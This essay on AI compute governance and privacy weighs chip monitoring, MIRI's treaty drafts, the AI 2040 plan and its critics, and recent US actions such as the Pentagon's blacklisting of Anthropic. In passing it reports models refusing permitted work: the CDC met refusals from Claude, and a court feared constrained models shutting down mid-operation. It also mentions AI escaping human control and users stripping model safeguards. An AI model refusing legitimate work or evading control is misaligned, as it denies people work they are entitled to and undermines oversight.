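Little of this is ready. Ansari rates physical inspection and cloud billing records as usable today, but finds that chips that securely count their own operations still need research. One estimate is that these chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough data centres. The secure mode on the H100 works for one chip at a time, while frontier training uses thousands. Ansari also quotes an earlier finding that detailed checks of a workload are "currently not possible without directly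 observing customer code or data". A government that imposed strict limits now would therefore need inspectors who could see much of what companies would rather keep private. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from other ones, so that inspectors at least don't see unrelated secrets.

A government can enforce a cap on the size of training runs without reading anyone's conversations, but it can't enforce a rule against using an existing model to design a pathogen that way, because the evidence is in the conversations. Baker and colleagues include users' prompts and the model's replies in the data that verifiers might need to test, preferably through systems that keep them confidential. People who care about privacy therefore have a reason to prefer early limits on training, since once somebody has trained a dangerous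 model, a government can only control how people use it.

### Acting on a breach

The mildest response is for a cloud company to suspend a customer, as already happens when customers break its terms. Stronger proposals would build enforcement into the chip. Each chip would need a digital licence that expires. Without a new one, the chip would stop or slow down, in one design to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

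Switching off chips could affect ordinary people more than any inspection would. If a government shut down a whole data centre because of one illegal training run, every hospital and shop that relied on it would lose service. Ansari expects many countries to reject a system that lets one government switch off everyone's chips.

Some researchers would therefore require several governments to approve a shutdown, or a large training run before it starts. Sastry and colleagues saw a danger in this too, because a rule that stops one reckless party from acting alone also lets any party block a useful technology.

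### A limit of sixteen chips

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They therefore want far stricter limits. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website (If Anyone Builds It), would set up a new international agency with a council of fifteen countries. A separate version by MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses mostly the same numbers but has the United States and China lead the council.

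Both versions would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance. Under the website's draft, they would also have to hand over all their training code and give inspectors supervised access to their data. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The threshold for Romney's register was a data centre roughly 6,000 times as powerful.

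Nearly all households would still fall below the limit. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, according to MIRI's *Summary*, so reaching the limit would take at least dozens of good home computers. People could also keep using existing chatbots. But the treaty would cover a university laboratory with three ordinary eight-chip servers, and the laboratory might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. The website's draft concedes that clusters of under 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. To find them, police would have to search sales records and question technicians, and would probably investigate people who had broken no rule.

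The rules on research would intrude more on people's lives. The treaty would restrict work on more efficient training, better AI chips and kinds of AI beyond machine learning. To enforce this, the agency could interview researchers and track where they work and where they are. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. One of its precedents is a centre founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. In case countries want severe penalties, the draft also cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for leaking nuclear secrets with treasonous intent.

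Two details of the If Anyone Builds It draft ought to worry a civil libertarian. The agency's director could tighten the limits at once if waiting posed a security risk, and would need the council's approval only after thirty days. The draft also allows lighter monitoring of military and intelligence data centres, so inspectors might have the least oversight of the institutions most able to oppress people.

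Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse a system for centralising chips and tracking researchers, but they think racing ahead is more dangerous because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest limiting abuse through narrow powers, public reporting and control by several countries. They also note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, but people who remember the phone-records programme are unlikely to find that reassuring.

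### Are AI chips like uranium?

Supporters of compute monitoring often compare it to nuclear controls. Sastry and colleagues liken making chips and training models to mining and enriching uranium. Each step is slow and expensive, and inspectors can monitor it.

The forum author dsj, who advised the American government on AI chip exports, rejects the comparison with uranium. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, so governments can guard the uranium without intruding on people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so in dsj's view strict control would intrude on everybody and might make authoritarian rule permanent. After months of looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses, dsj concluded that there probably isn't one, but still accepts some export controls and know-your-customer rules.

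This objection is weak against counting chips. A register records where a chip is, and the entry is the same whether the chip is forecasting the weather or training a chatbot. The objection is much stronger against reading workloads, because an inspector who has to examine code and data will also see legitimate work. The fingerprinting research reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

Inspectors can also use the physical differences between training a model and running one. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips. A regulator could therefore require slow connections, which would hinder training but let owners run existing models, without inspecting what the chips compute. This may not work for long, since Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, using ordinary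 internet connections.

dsj's conclusion is too broad. Someone who chats with a finished model is much like someone who uses electricity from a reactor, and a government that monitors only training can leave that person alone. The comparison with uranium fails once a model's weights are public, because anyone can copy them, unlike enriched uranium. The comparison also leaves out the choke points that worry the Competitive Enterprise Institute, because a government can control who owns AI chips without reading anyone's files.

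### When smaller machines are enough

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train them falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s can perform that many in about a week, so a cluster too small for the treaty to monitor could produce a model that the treaty now forbids. Roughly four years after that, one home computer could train the same model in a week. This projection is crude. The trend may slow, and a home computer may lack the memory, but faster chips would bring the date forward.

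Inspections would become much harder long before then. A smaller training run uses fewer chips, so inspectors have to sample far more chips to detect it. By Shavit's figures, with ten million H100s in the world, it would take about 6,000 inspections a year to catch a run of about 10²⁶ operations, and 2.4 million to catch one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020.

Nobody could train a model at anywhere near frontier scale today by linking thousands of home computers. The largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten, and even that run used dedicated AI chips.

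Regulators who care only about the most advanced models can raise their threshold as training gets cheaper. Sastry and colleagues expected that training frontier models would keep requiring enormous clusters, which would stay easy to find. They would let older capabilities spread and use the time to build defences against them. This approach doesn't help someone who thinks a particular capability would be fatal in anyone's hands, because the limit would have to stay fixed while smaller and smaller machines became able to reach it.

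The treaty restricts research because monitoring data centres would no longer be enough if training kept needing less computing power. Scher and colleagues say that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". They would therefore monitor several thousand researchers to avoid monitoring everyone. This would work only if the ban held almost everywhere, because a single invention can make a large difference. They cite an estimate that the transformer architecture behind today's language models cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to some two years of normal progress.

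### Bostrom's freedom tags

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if almost anyone could cause a catastrophe. He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Suppose physics had allowed people to make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use one, cities would not survive for long.

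Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will eventually reach a point where devastation is extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly doing what nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably stop states. Bostrom described an extreme remedy, a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers would analyse the recordings, and human officers would review anything suspicious and decide whether to intervene. He chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of how else a government could use such a system.

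Bostrom argued that very thorough surveillance and effective global government would protect against many possible black balls, and that this is a serious reason to want both. How serious depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He didn't claim that it was true, although he thought nobody could reasonably be confident that it was false. He also didn't recommend building such a system, and he warned that a despot might take it over and become impossible to remove. A government might hope to avoid this by building the system and leaving it switched off until an emergency, but Bostrom warned that this is risky too, because somebody else might switch it on.

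## Would the AI 2040 plan create a surveillance state?

The AI 2040 plan, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is a serious recommendation, unlike Bostrom's freedom tags. It has prompted the most detailed public argument so far about whether limits on AI lead to a surveillance state. Counting chips under the plan would involve little surveillance of ordinary people. But nearly all use of advanced AI would take place in data centres that governments could tap, and the plan does little to stop governments reading what people write to the AI.

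### The deal

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its story, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't a listed author, summarises the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which uses the plan's other name.

The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, then look for the ones already in use. The authors estimate that the governments would find 98.5 per cent of these, all of which would go to licensed data centres that both countries audit. They calculate that if one side hid the other 1.5 per cent, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

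Either government could also halt the work on these chips at any time. The AI 2040 plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after nuclear deterrence, because a government that shut down its rival's chips would expect to lose its own. This threat is meant to hold the deal together. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had signed it.

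AI companies would keep training models under a ceiling that both governments raise together, and would pause in the mid-2030s, when the models are about as capable as the best human experts. Those AIs would then work on making superintelligence safe. Nearly all research would be public, but after 2030 no company could train new open-weight models. Around 2040, governments would give the final say over nuclear weapons to AIs they had come to trust, so that nobody could use the weapons in a coup. Politicians would still run everyday policy.

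AI 2040 aims to finish within a decade or two, partly for the sake of liberty. Training keeps getting cheaper, and Alexander writes that stopping this altogether could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". The plan also avoids MIRI's proposal to track researchers. When a reader of the AI Futures Project announcement asked for a ban on sharing new discoveries, one of the authors replied that a ban would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that restricting speech is generally bad. The author was still open to a ban if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm. Openness makes the plan less safe because secret projects could use the shared discoveries. AI 2040's rough guess is that two-thirds of progress in algorithms would leak to any such projects, compared with about a seventh if researchers had to stay sealed inside the data centres.

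### The comparison with medicines

Alexander compares chip rules with the rules on Xanax and Adderall, and distinguishes the direct burden of a rule from what governments do to enforce it. The direct burden of controlling Xanax is small, since a month's supply still sells for about $14, although patients miss prescriptions and sometimes face severe shortages. Enforcement of the American ban on cocaine, by contrast, led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. In the Astral Codex Ten post on chip regulation, Alexander predicts that AI chips will be like Xanax, because there are even fewer factories to inspect and bigger companies own them.

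Cocaine and Xanax fall under the same American statute, so the text of a law doesn't determine how it will be enforced. The size of the black market matters more. AI chips are expensive and frontier training requires thousands of them, so they would be hard to sell on the street. Police would rarely have reason to search homes for them. Alexander's comparison therefore works well for the chips themselves.

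It works less well for what people do with them. Pharmacies must enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can read, and in some states the police can search it without a warrant. So even Alexander's mild example includes a government record of private behaviour.

Alexander lists three real losses of freedom from the plan's chip rules. The chip industry would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries in strictness of regulation to about the 95th, though his first guess was only the 75th. Buyers of phones and computers might pay a temporary tax. Companies could no longer train new open-weight models. The list omits the special economic zones mentioned in his summary of the whole plan, where all the governments involved would heavily monitor AI-assisted industry so that nobody could turn a technology for curing cancer into a weapon.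 That is much more monitoring than paperwork for chipmakers, although most of it would be of factories, not homes.

### Who could read the conversations?

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made the most specific privacy objection, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026). The plan would check what the chips are doing by using optical taps, which copy the signals passing through data centres' cables. According to 1a3orn, governments could then read what people send to AI models as plain text. AI 2040 predicts that almost the whole economy will run on AI by then, so a government with the taps could read a company's product designs or an opposition candidate's campaign strategy.

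The plan's main protection is zero data retention, a provider's commitment to keep no record of what users send to a model. Chatbots and most business uses, including medicine and law, would count as lower risk and could have this protection, but only on models some way behind the frontier. Companies would have to keep records when they used AI to build robots or chips, or to do research that could help someone engineer a pandemic.

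1a3orn thinks these guarantees are weak because the plan caps how much compute can run without records. The worldwide cap would be equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips. The equivalent of another 100 million could run under "probabilistic" zero data retention, which presumably means keeping a random sample, and 100 billion could run with no such protection. If the world used all three allowances in full, only about a millionth of the computing would be fully private.

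Private use might be more common than that fraction suggests. If a billion people shared the 100,000 chips, each chip would serve 10,000 people. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second, a round number chosen for illustration, each person would get about 8,600 tokens a day, or some 6,000 words. That is plenty for ordinary chatting but far too little for a newspaper or a law firm that has thousands of AI agents working all day. These are the kinds of organisation that most need to keep secrets from a government.

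1a3orn also points out that nothing in the plan would force governments to respect the private allowance, writing that on privacy its authors "have a hope, which is not a plan." The plan includes elaborate threats to stop either country from leaving the deal, but none to stop either from secretly keeping records.

One of the authors replied that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives. If the race continued, fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI, and the public would know less about how they trained and regulated it. The author added that the plan "would still work OK" with far more private computing and no ban on open weights. This is a large concession, because it makes two of the things 1a3orn most dislikes optional. But the problem of enforcement remains. The hashing method described earlier, which lets inspectors check for undeclared work without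 keeping readable traffic, would help if engineers could make it work at this scale and governments chose it over taps that show them more.

### Open weights and encryption

People who want privacy today can run an open-weight model on their own machine. The ban would not affect models that people already have, and nobody would search computers for them, but those models would become increasingly outdated. 1a3orn notes that hobbyists would not be the only ones affected. A medium-sized company can run an open model on servers it controls, and some start-ups host open models in ways designed to prevent even the host from reading conversations.

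Another reader of 1a3orn's post replied that very few people use such models, so the loss would be small. 1a3orn answered by comparing the models to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it. When many people encrypt their messages, a government can't treat encryption as a sign of guilt. People who don't encrypt now can also start later, for example after joining a protest movement that officials dislike.

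The second half of this argument applies to open models even if few people use them now. The first half depends on many people using them. Encryption became common when popular messaging apps turned it on by default, but someone who runs a private AI model today still stands out.

Supporters of the plan also doubt that open models would survive without it. Alexander says the latest ones cost over $100 million to train, and asks whether companies would still give models away if training cost $10 billion in 2030. 1a3orn agrees that open models' chances of surviving are "pretty low", but sees no reason to stop defending them. If open models are likely to disappear anyway, people would probably lose the privacy they offer even without the plan, so the plan deserves less of the blame.

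The plan would require companies to publish their algorithms instead of their models' weights. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), by some of the plan's authors, argues that training code lets outsiders check for hidden agendas better than finished weights do, because weights are still mostly unreadable numbers. One reader interested in auditing said they would rather have the weights. An author then admitted that the passage was somewhat misleading, since most of the training data would stay hidden. Published algorithms might still make models more trustworthy, but they wouldn't protect privacy, because people still couldn't run the models at home.

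The case for the ban is mostly about misuse. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model. The author who offered to drop the ban accepted that terrorists would then probably engineer pandemics eventually, but hoped that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. People who doubt that these defences would work have a strong reason to keep the ban despite the loss of privacy.

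### Krier and the machinery of the state

Séb Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. AI 2040 predicted that the leading AI companies would oppose the plan and find rationalisations for doing so, and Krier joked about being "an evil lab employee". His employer has a stake in the outcome, but that doesn't make his argument weaker.

Krier published nine objections, which the authors' response quotes, and the third is about state power. He argues that the worst horrors of the past have more often come from governments than from commerce, and that the plan gives the state the structures it would need for repression. In his view, the plan's monitoring is "basically designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse". For example, Beijing could use the taps to detect an American company training a forbidden model, but an American couldn't use them to find out that the FBI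 was reading her conversations.

The authors replied that the American government can already see what is happening in data centres if it wants to. The president can use the Defense Production Act to take control of a company, or use export controls to stop it from releasing a model. They asked how the plan gives the government "more power than they already have".

Another forum reader answered that the government now usually has to demand records from a company and give a reason. It can lie about the reason, but it still has to go through the company, which can refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, or go to court. A tap would let officials go around the company. In the discussion of the response, one author conceded that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

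Their other reply, that public research would spread power, is stronger against some kinds of abuse. When officials block a model today, outsiders often can't tell whether it was more dangerous than competing models. Under the plan, academics, rival companies and judges could examine the evidence. That would hinder the official in Patel's tariff example and make it harder for a company or government to train a secret political loyalty into a model.

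But this transparency covers how companies build models, while much of what Krier fears is how governments would use them. A government could publish every line of training code and still secretly read its critics' conversations. The AI 2040 plan does not explain how anyone outside the government would find out.

They also expect the plan to create more leading AI companies, with about ten in 2035 that have at least a quarter of the leader's compute, spread across three to six countries. One reader suggested that companies unable to compete on ability would compete on privacy, and that European governments sharing an AI provider would set up strict audits to stop each other from spying. Alexander is less hopeful. He notes that the American government can order foreign companies to block American users, and that the companies always comply. Having more companies in more countries might well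 prevent a world dictatorship, but it would do less to protect people from their own government.

Krier's sixth objection raises a harder problem to fix. The plan says people in both countries will be able to see what regulators are doing and why, and Krier asks whether its authors know how the Chinese state works. They answered by explaining why Beijing would want a deal, but not why it would tolerate that kind of scrutiny. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that the plan ignores the possibility that AI will strengthen the Communist Party's control at home. It also criticises the plan for assuming that a US president could carry it out alone, when Congress, the courts and the states all have a say. Those US checks make the plan less likely to happen, but if it did happen, they would also be some of the best protection against the abuses Krier describes.

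Krier also mocks a proposed "heavy tax on AI persuasion". The tax deserves more attention than either side gave it, because someone in government would have to decide which of an AI's statements count as persuasion. The authors admitted they don't much like the proposal and would welcome a better one.

### Who settles a dispute?

According to 1a3orn, the plan explains how two governments would watch and threaten each other but not how they would agree on what to forbid. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators don't. The president calls Xi Jinping, they shout and bargain, and Xi eventually agrees. More generally, countries would ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

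1a3orn compares this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results from a plain contest of strength. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and considered even loose bargaining an improvement on the present. The lack of structure would matter a great deal to a company or researcher subject to a ban. The plan suggests using courts as a "backstop" for domestic regulators, but nobody could appeal against a bargain between two presidents.

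The shut-off switch makes the lack of procedure more dangerous. 1a3orn points out that nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal, since radar can detect a missile launch. Signs that an AI project is getting out of control would be much more ambiguous, and a government might use the switch for unrelated reasons, such as a belief that its rival's economy depends more on AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, nevertheless prefers this kind of switch to one that a government could use selectively. If the switch works as intended, pressing it shuts down everyone's AI, including that of whoever pressed it, so it is a poor weapon against dissidents.

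### Phones and laptops

The plan's initial rules don't apply to ordinary phones and computers. Alexander reports the authors' estimate that someone would have to link 5 to 10 per cent of all such devices in the world to train one frontier model. The Chinese government could perhaps force that many owners to take part, but not secretly.

If the world is on course to make about twice as much consumer hardware as it does today, the AI 2040 plan suggests a cap-and-trade scheme, chips redesigned so that they can't train AI, or both. Under cap-and-trade, manufacturers would need a tradable permit for each ordinary chip, and buyers would in effect pay a tax. The cap wouldn't apply to redesigned chips. Alexander stresses that nobody would need a licence for a laptop or lose a laptop they already had.

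He also suggests that the world might be able to skip this step if AI doesn't cause an economic boom. That is doubtful, because by his own figures production would reach the threshold in the mid-2030s even at current growth rates, several years before the plan is due to end. The plan also forecasts a boom, with the economy growing by more than 100 per cent in some years, which would presumably bring the date forward. Controls on consumer hardware are therefore a likely part of the plan.

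Readers of Alexander's post disagreed about whether redesigned chips are possible. Some argued that graphics and AI use much of the same mathematics, so a chip that could do no AI would also be bad at games. Others replied that AI chips are specialised enough for a regulator to tell them apart from other chips, and that making training many times more expensive would suffice. One reason for caution is that in 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, and by mid-2022 miners had found a way to run them at full speed.

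A chip that is slow at AI training doesn't report on its owner, but a chip designed to detect forbidden work has to examine what the owner is doing, even if it sends that information to nobody. A reader who runs old server hardware at home objected to this, and said the plan would be acceptable only if it never touched machines that can run from a household socket. Neither Alexander nor AI 2040 can promise that, because the limit exists to stop consumer hardware from becoming powerful enough to be dangerous.

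### Does the fear depend on doubting superintelligence?

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that people who call the plan authoritarian mostly don't expect superintelligence soon. One example is the technologist Ramez Naam, who accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but says its proposals violate at least the spirit of the First Amendment and of the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches. He also calls the threat made up, but says evidence of AI improving itself quickly and escaping control would change his mind.

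Mowshowitz answers that free countries accepted severe restrictions during the world wars and the Covid pandemic without becoming totalitarian. This is true, but those emergencies were shorter than the plan, which would last a decade or more. People could also see the enemy or the disease, whereas if the plan worked, they would never see the disaster its rules were meant to prevent.

Buterin thinks the disagreement depends mainly on what each side expects from AI. He would side with the critics if AI turns out to be a normal technology, but would be closer to AI 2040 if superintelligence is coming in 2030. Since he doesn't know which is true, he suggests that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, that would make them more willing to slow down. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have ignored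 many earlier red lines.

The argument about privacy doesn't fit this pattern, because more capable AI makes both the plan and its taps matter more. A government that could read everything people typed into AI would learn a limited amount if AI remained a modest tool, but almost everything if nearly all thinking in business and politics went through it. 1a3orn makes this point explicitly, and another critic who firmly expects superintelligence said this expectation was central to some of their concerns.

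Kokotajlo thinks humans will more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continues. Alexander adds that even if they don't, one company or government may end up with most of the power. A flawed treaty with ten competing companies could leave people freer than that, but it would be a large and needless intrusion if AI would otherwise develop slowly and stay under control.

### The same plan without its safeguards

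A commenter on 1a3orn's post, Thane, argued that every such plan has a nearly identical version in which the people carrying it out take the power for themselves. Thane said that if a group of governments and companies can choose either version, it will always be in their interest to choose the one that gives them the power. Thane gave the example of the AI 2040 plan without zero data retention, and asked why China would agree to the version that includes it. Thane doubts that anything short of shutting down AI development can avoid the problem.

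An author replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be far better than one dictator. That is a fair defence of a worse version of the plan as a lesser evil, but it gives no reason to expect the plan as written.

Some of the best evidence for Thane's argument comes from the plan's supporters. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would ban open weights and never require companies to publish their algorithms. The plan's authors expect the leading AI companies and much of the executive branch to dislike that requirement. One of them said that full research transparency is not a "load bearing part" of the plan, which could work with less. That may be true for controlling AI, but the reply to Krier relies on transparency to spread power. If both points are right, governments could drop one of the main protections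 against their own power and still have a working system for controlling AI.

AI companies might not remain private under the plan. A reader of the original announcement argued that any government convinced enough to sign such a deal would also be convinced enough to take over its AI companies, and that American law would probably allow it. AI 2040 doesn't propose nationalisation, and it argues that transparency would make it harder for the government to bully companies, but it offers no specific barrier to a takeover.

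A safeguard is more likely to survive when the people in power need it themselves. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want the other's inspectors to read its citizens' conversations or its companies' secrets, so both have a reason to insist on monitoring equipment that can't produce readable text. Such equipment would protect people from the foreign government, but their own government could still install a second tap that does produce readable text.

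## How have governments used the power over AI they already have?

Governments are already using the powers they have over AI, though the AI 2040 debate is mostly about powers that no government has yet. Since 2023 the American government has made AI companies file reports, attached conditions to chip sales, blacklisted a leading developer and cut off access to that developer's best models for eighteen days. It did all this without a statute written for AI. China has written rules for AI and uses them for censorship.

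### Reporting duties in 2023

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, at the same threshold as in Romney's later bill. Congress had passed no law on this, so Biden, citing national security, relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that lets the government collect information about industries important to defence. Republican critics answered that Congress never meant this Korean War law to be used for inspecting software.

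The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal a "dangerous executive order that hinders AI innovation". Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) recounts that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz read the promise out with approval on their podcast. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. It had lasted nearly fifteen months, and nobody showed that an official had misused a company's report. This is only weak evidence against the view that officials abuse every power they get, because the order let them gather information but not block anything.

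### Customer checks on chips

The Trump administration later wrote know-your-customer rules of its own. In January 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to allow sales of certain AI chips to China under a set of conditions, which Astral Codex Ten lists. A chipmaker must identify its customers, show that they identify theirs, and vouch for physical security wherever the chips end up. An outside laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported. The customers must promise not to disclose the weights of any AI trained on the chips without informing the American government.

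Scott Alexander complains that the people who called AI 2040's chip rules dystopian said nothing about these conditions. The comparison is slightly unfair to those critics, because the conditions came with permission to sell chips that companies otherwise couldn't sell, and governments have long asked questions about what leaves the country. But the promise about weights deserved more attention, because it gives Washington advance notice of open-weight models trained on those chips and Congress never voted on it. Companies also have few ways to challenge such conditions, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the general statute that people use to sue federal agencies.

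### The Pentagon blacklists a supplier

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which prompted Dwarkesh Patel's warning about safety laws, began as an argument over contract terms. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for eighteen months, cleared it for top-secret work and given it a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had always forbidden the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated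 when they wrote existing law.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

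Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Treasury, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs stopped using Claude within days, though none had been involved in the dispute. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes meant to keep sabotaged products out of government systems. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the Californian case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, no other American company has received the designation.

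The Pentagon's whole justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also listed as a risk that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he told Anthropic's chief executive in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

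The Pentagon's basic concern is reasonable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, the lawyer Joel Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon could have bought a different model. The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog notes that it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, but it chose a rarely used security law instead.

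### Two courts disagree

Each statute sends challenges to a different court, so Anthropic had to sue twice. It won the California case. The older statute, from about 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no basis for thinking that Anthropic would do so. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model. It also admitted procedural errors, and its records did not show which milder measures it had considered, although the statute requires it to rule them out. In August 2026 Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. She cancelled the designation and blocked both the ban across agencies and the order to contractors.

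Anthropic lost the Washington case, which concerned the second statute. That 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology industry association, two of the three appeals judges took "manipulate" to mean only skilful control in their September decision. On that reading, the company's motives were irrelevant, and even openly negotiated limits on a product could count as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception.

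The majority also rejected the retaliation claim and raised the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). There was little evidence for this fear. Lin found that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once the military has it, and cannot see what the military asks it. A model might still refuse a task because of how the company trained it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025 while using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The risk of refusals is a good reason to test a model before relying on it, or to buy another one, but not to treat its maker as a saboteur.

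The judges in Washington had already shown how much weight they gave to military judgement in April, when they refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case, quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Anthropic put the harm at up to billions of dollars in lost contracts.

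Both cases are unfinished. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost, and the government's appeal in California was still open. In Congress, a draft of the next defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using the label on an American company merely for declining contract terms. At least some sceptics of new AI laws also objected to the government's use of existing ones, and backed Anthropic in court. Patel and Dean Ball joined one brief, and the Cato Institute joined another.

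### Eighteen days without Fable

In early June 2026, Trump issued an executive order on testing frontier models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* quotes the order's claim of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers. Within two weeks, Trump's Commerce Department took two of the most advanced models in the world off the market.

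Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, which was especially good at cybersecurity, was mostly for vetted organisations. Three days later the department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The German broadcaster DW reported that the order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its customers were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone.

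The stated reason was security. Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had warned that users might get around the models' safeguards, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something. Officials often send these letters to firms that sell chipmaking equipment to China. But Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that they had never used export law against the mere use of a model.

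Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the letter was legally doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it covered every foreigner. The department's rules treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But people who chat with Fable receive only its answers, not its weights or code, and the department had said in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count as a release.

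Officials could reply that a foreign laboratory might ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained about this practice, called distillation. The essay answers by comparing it to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country does not cover that version.

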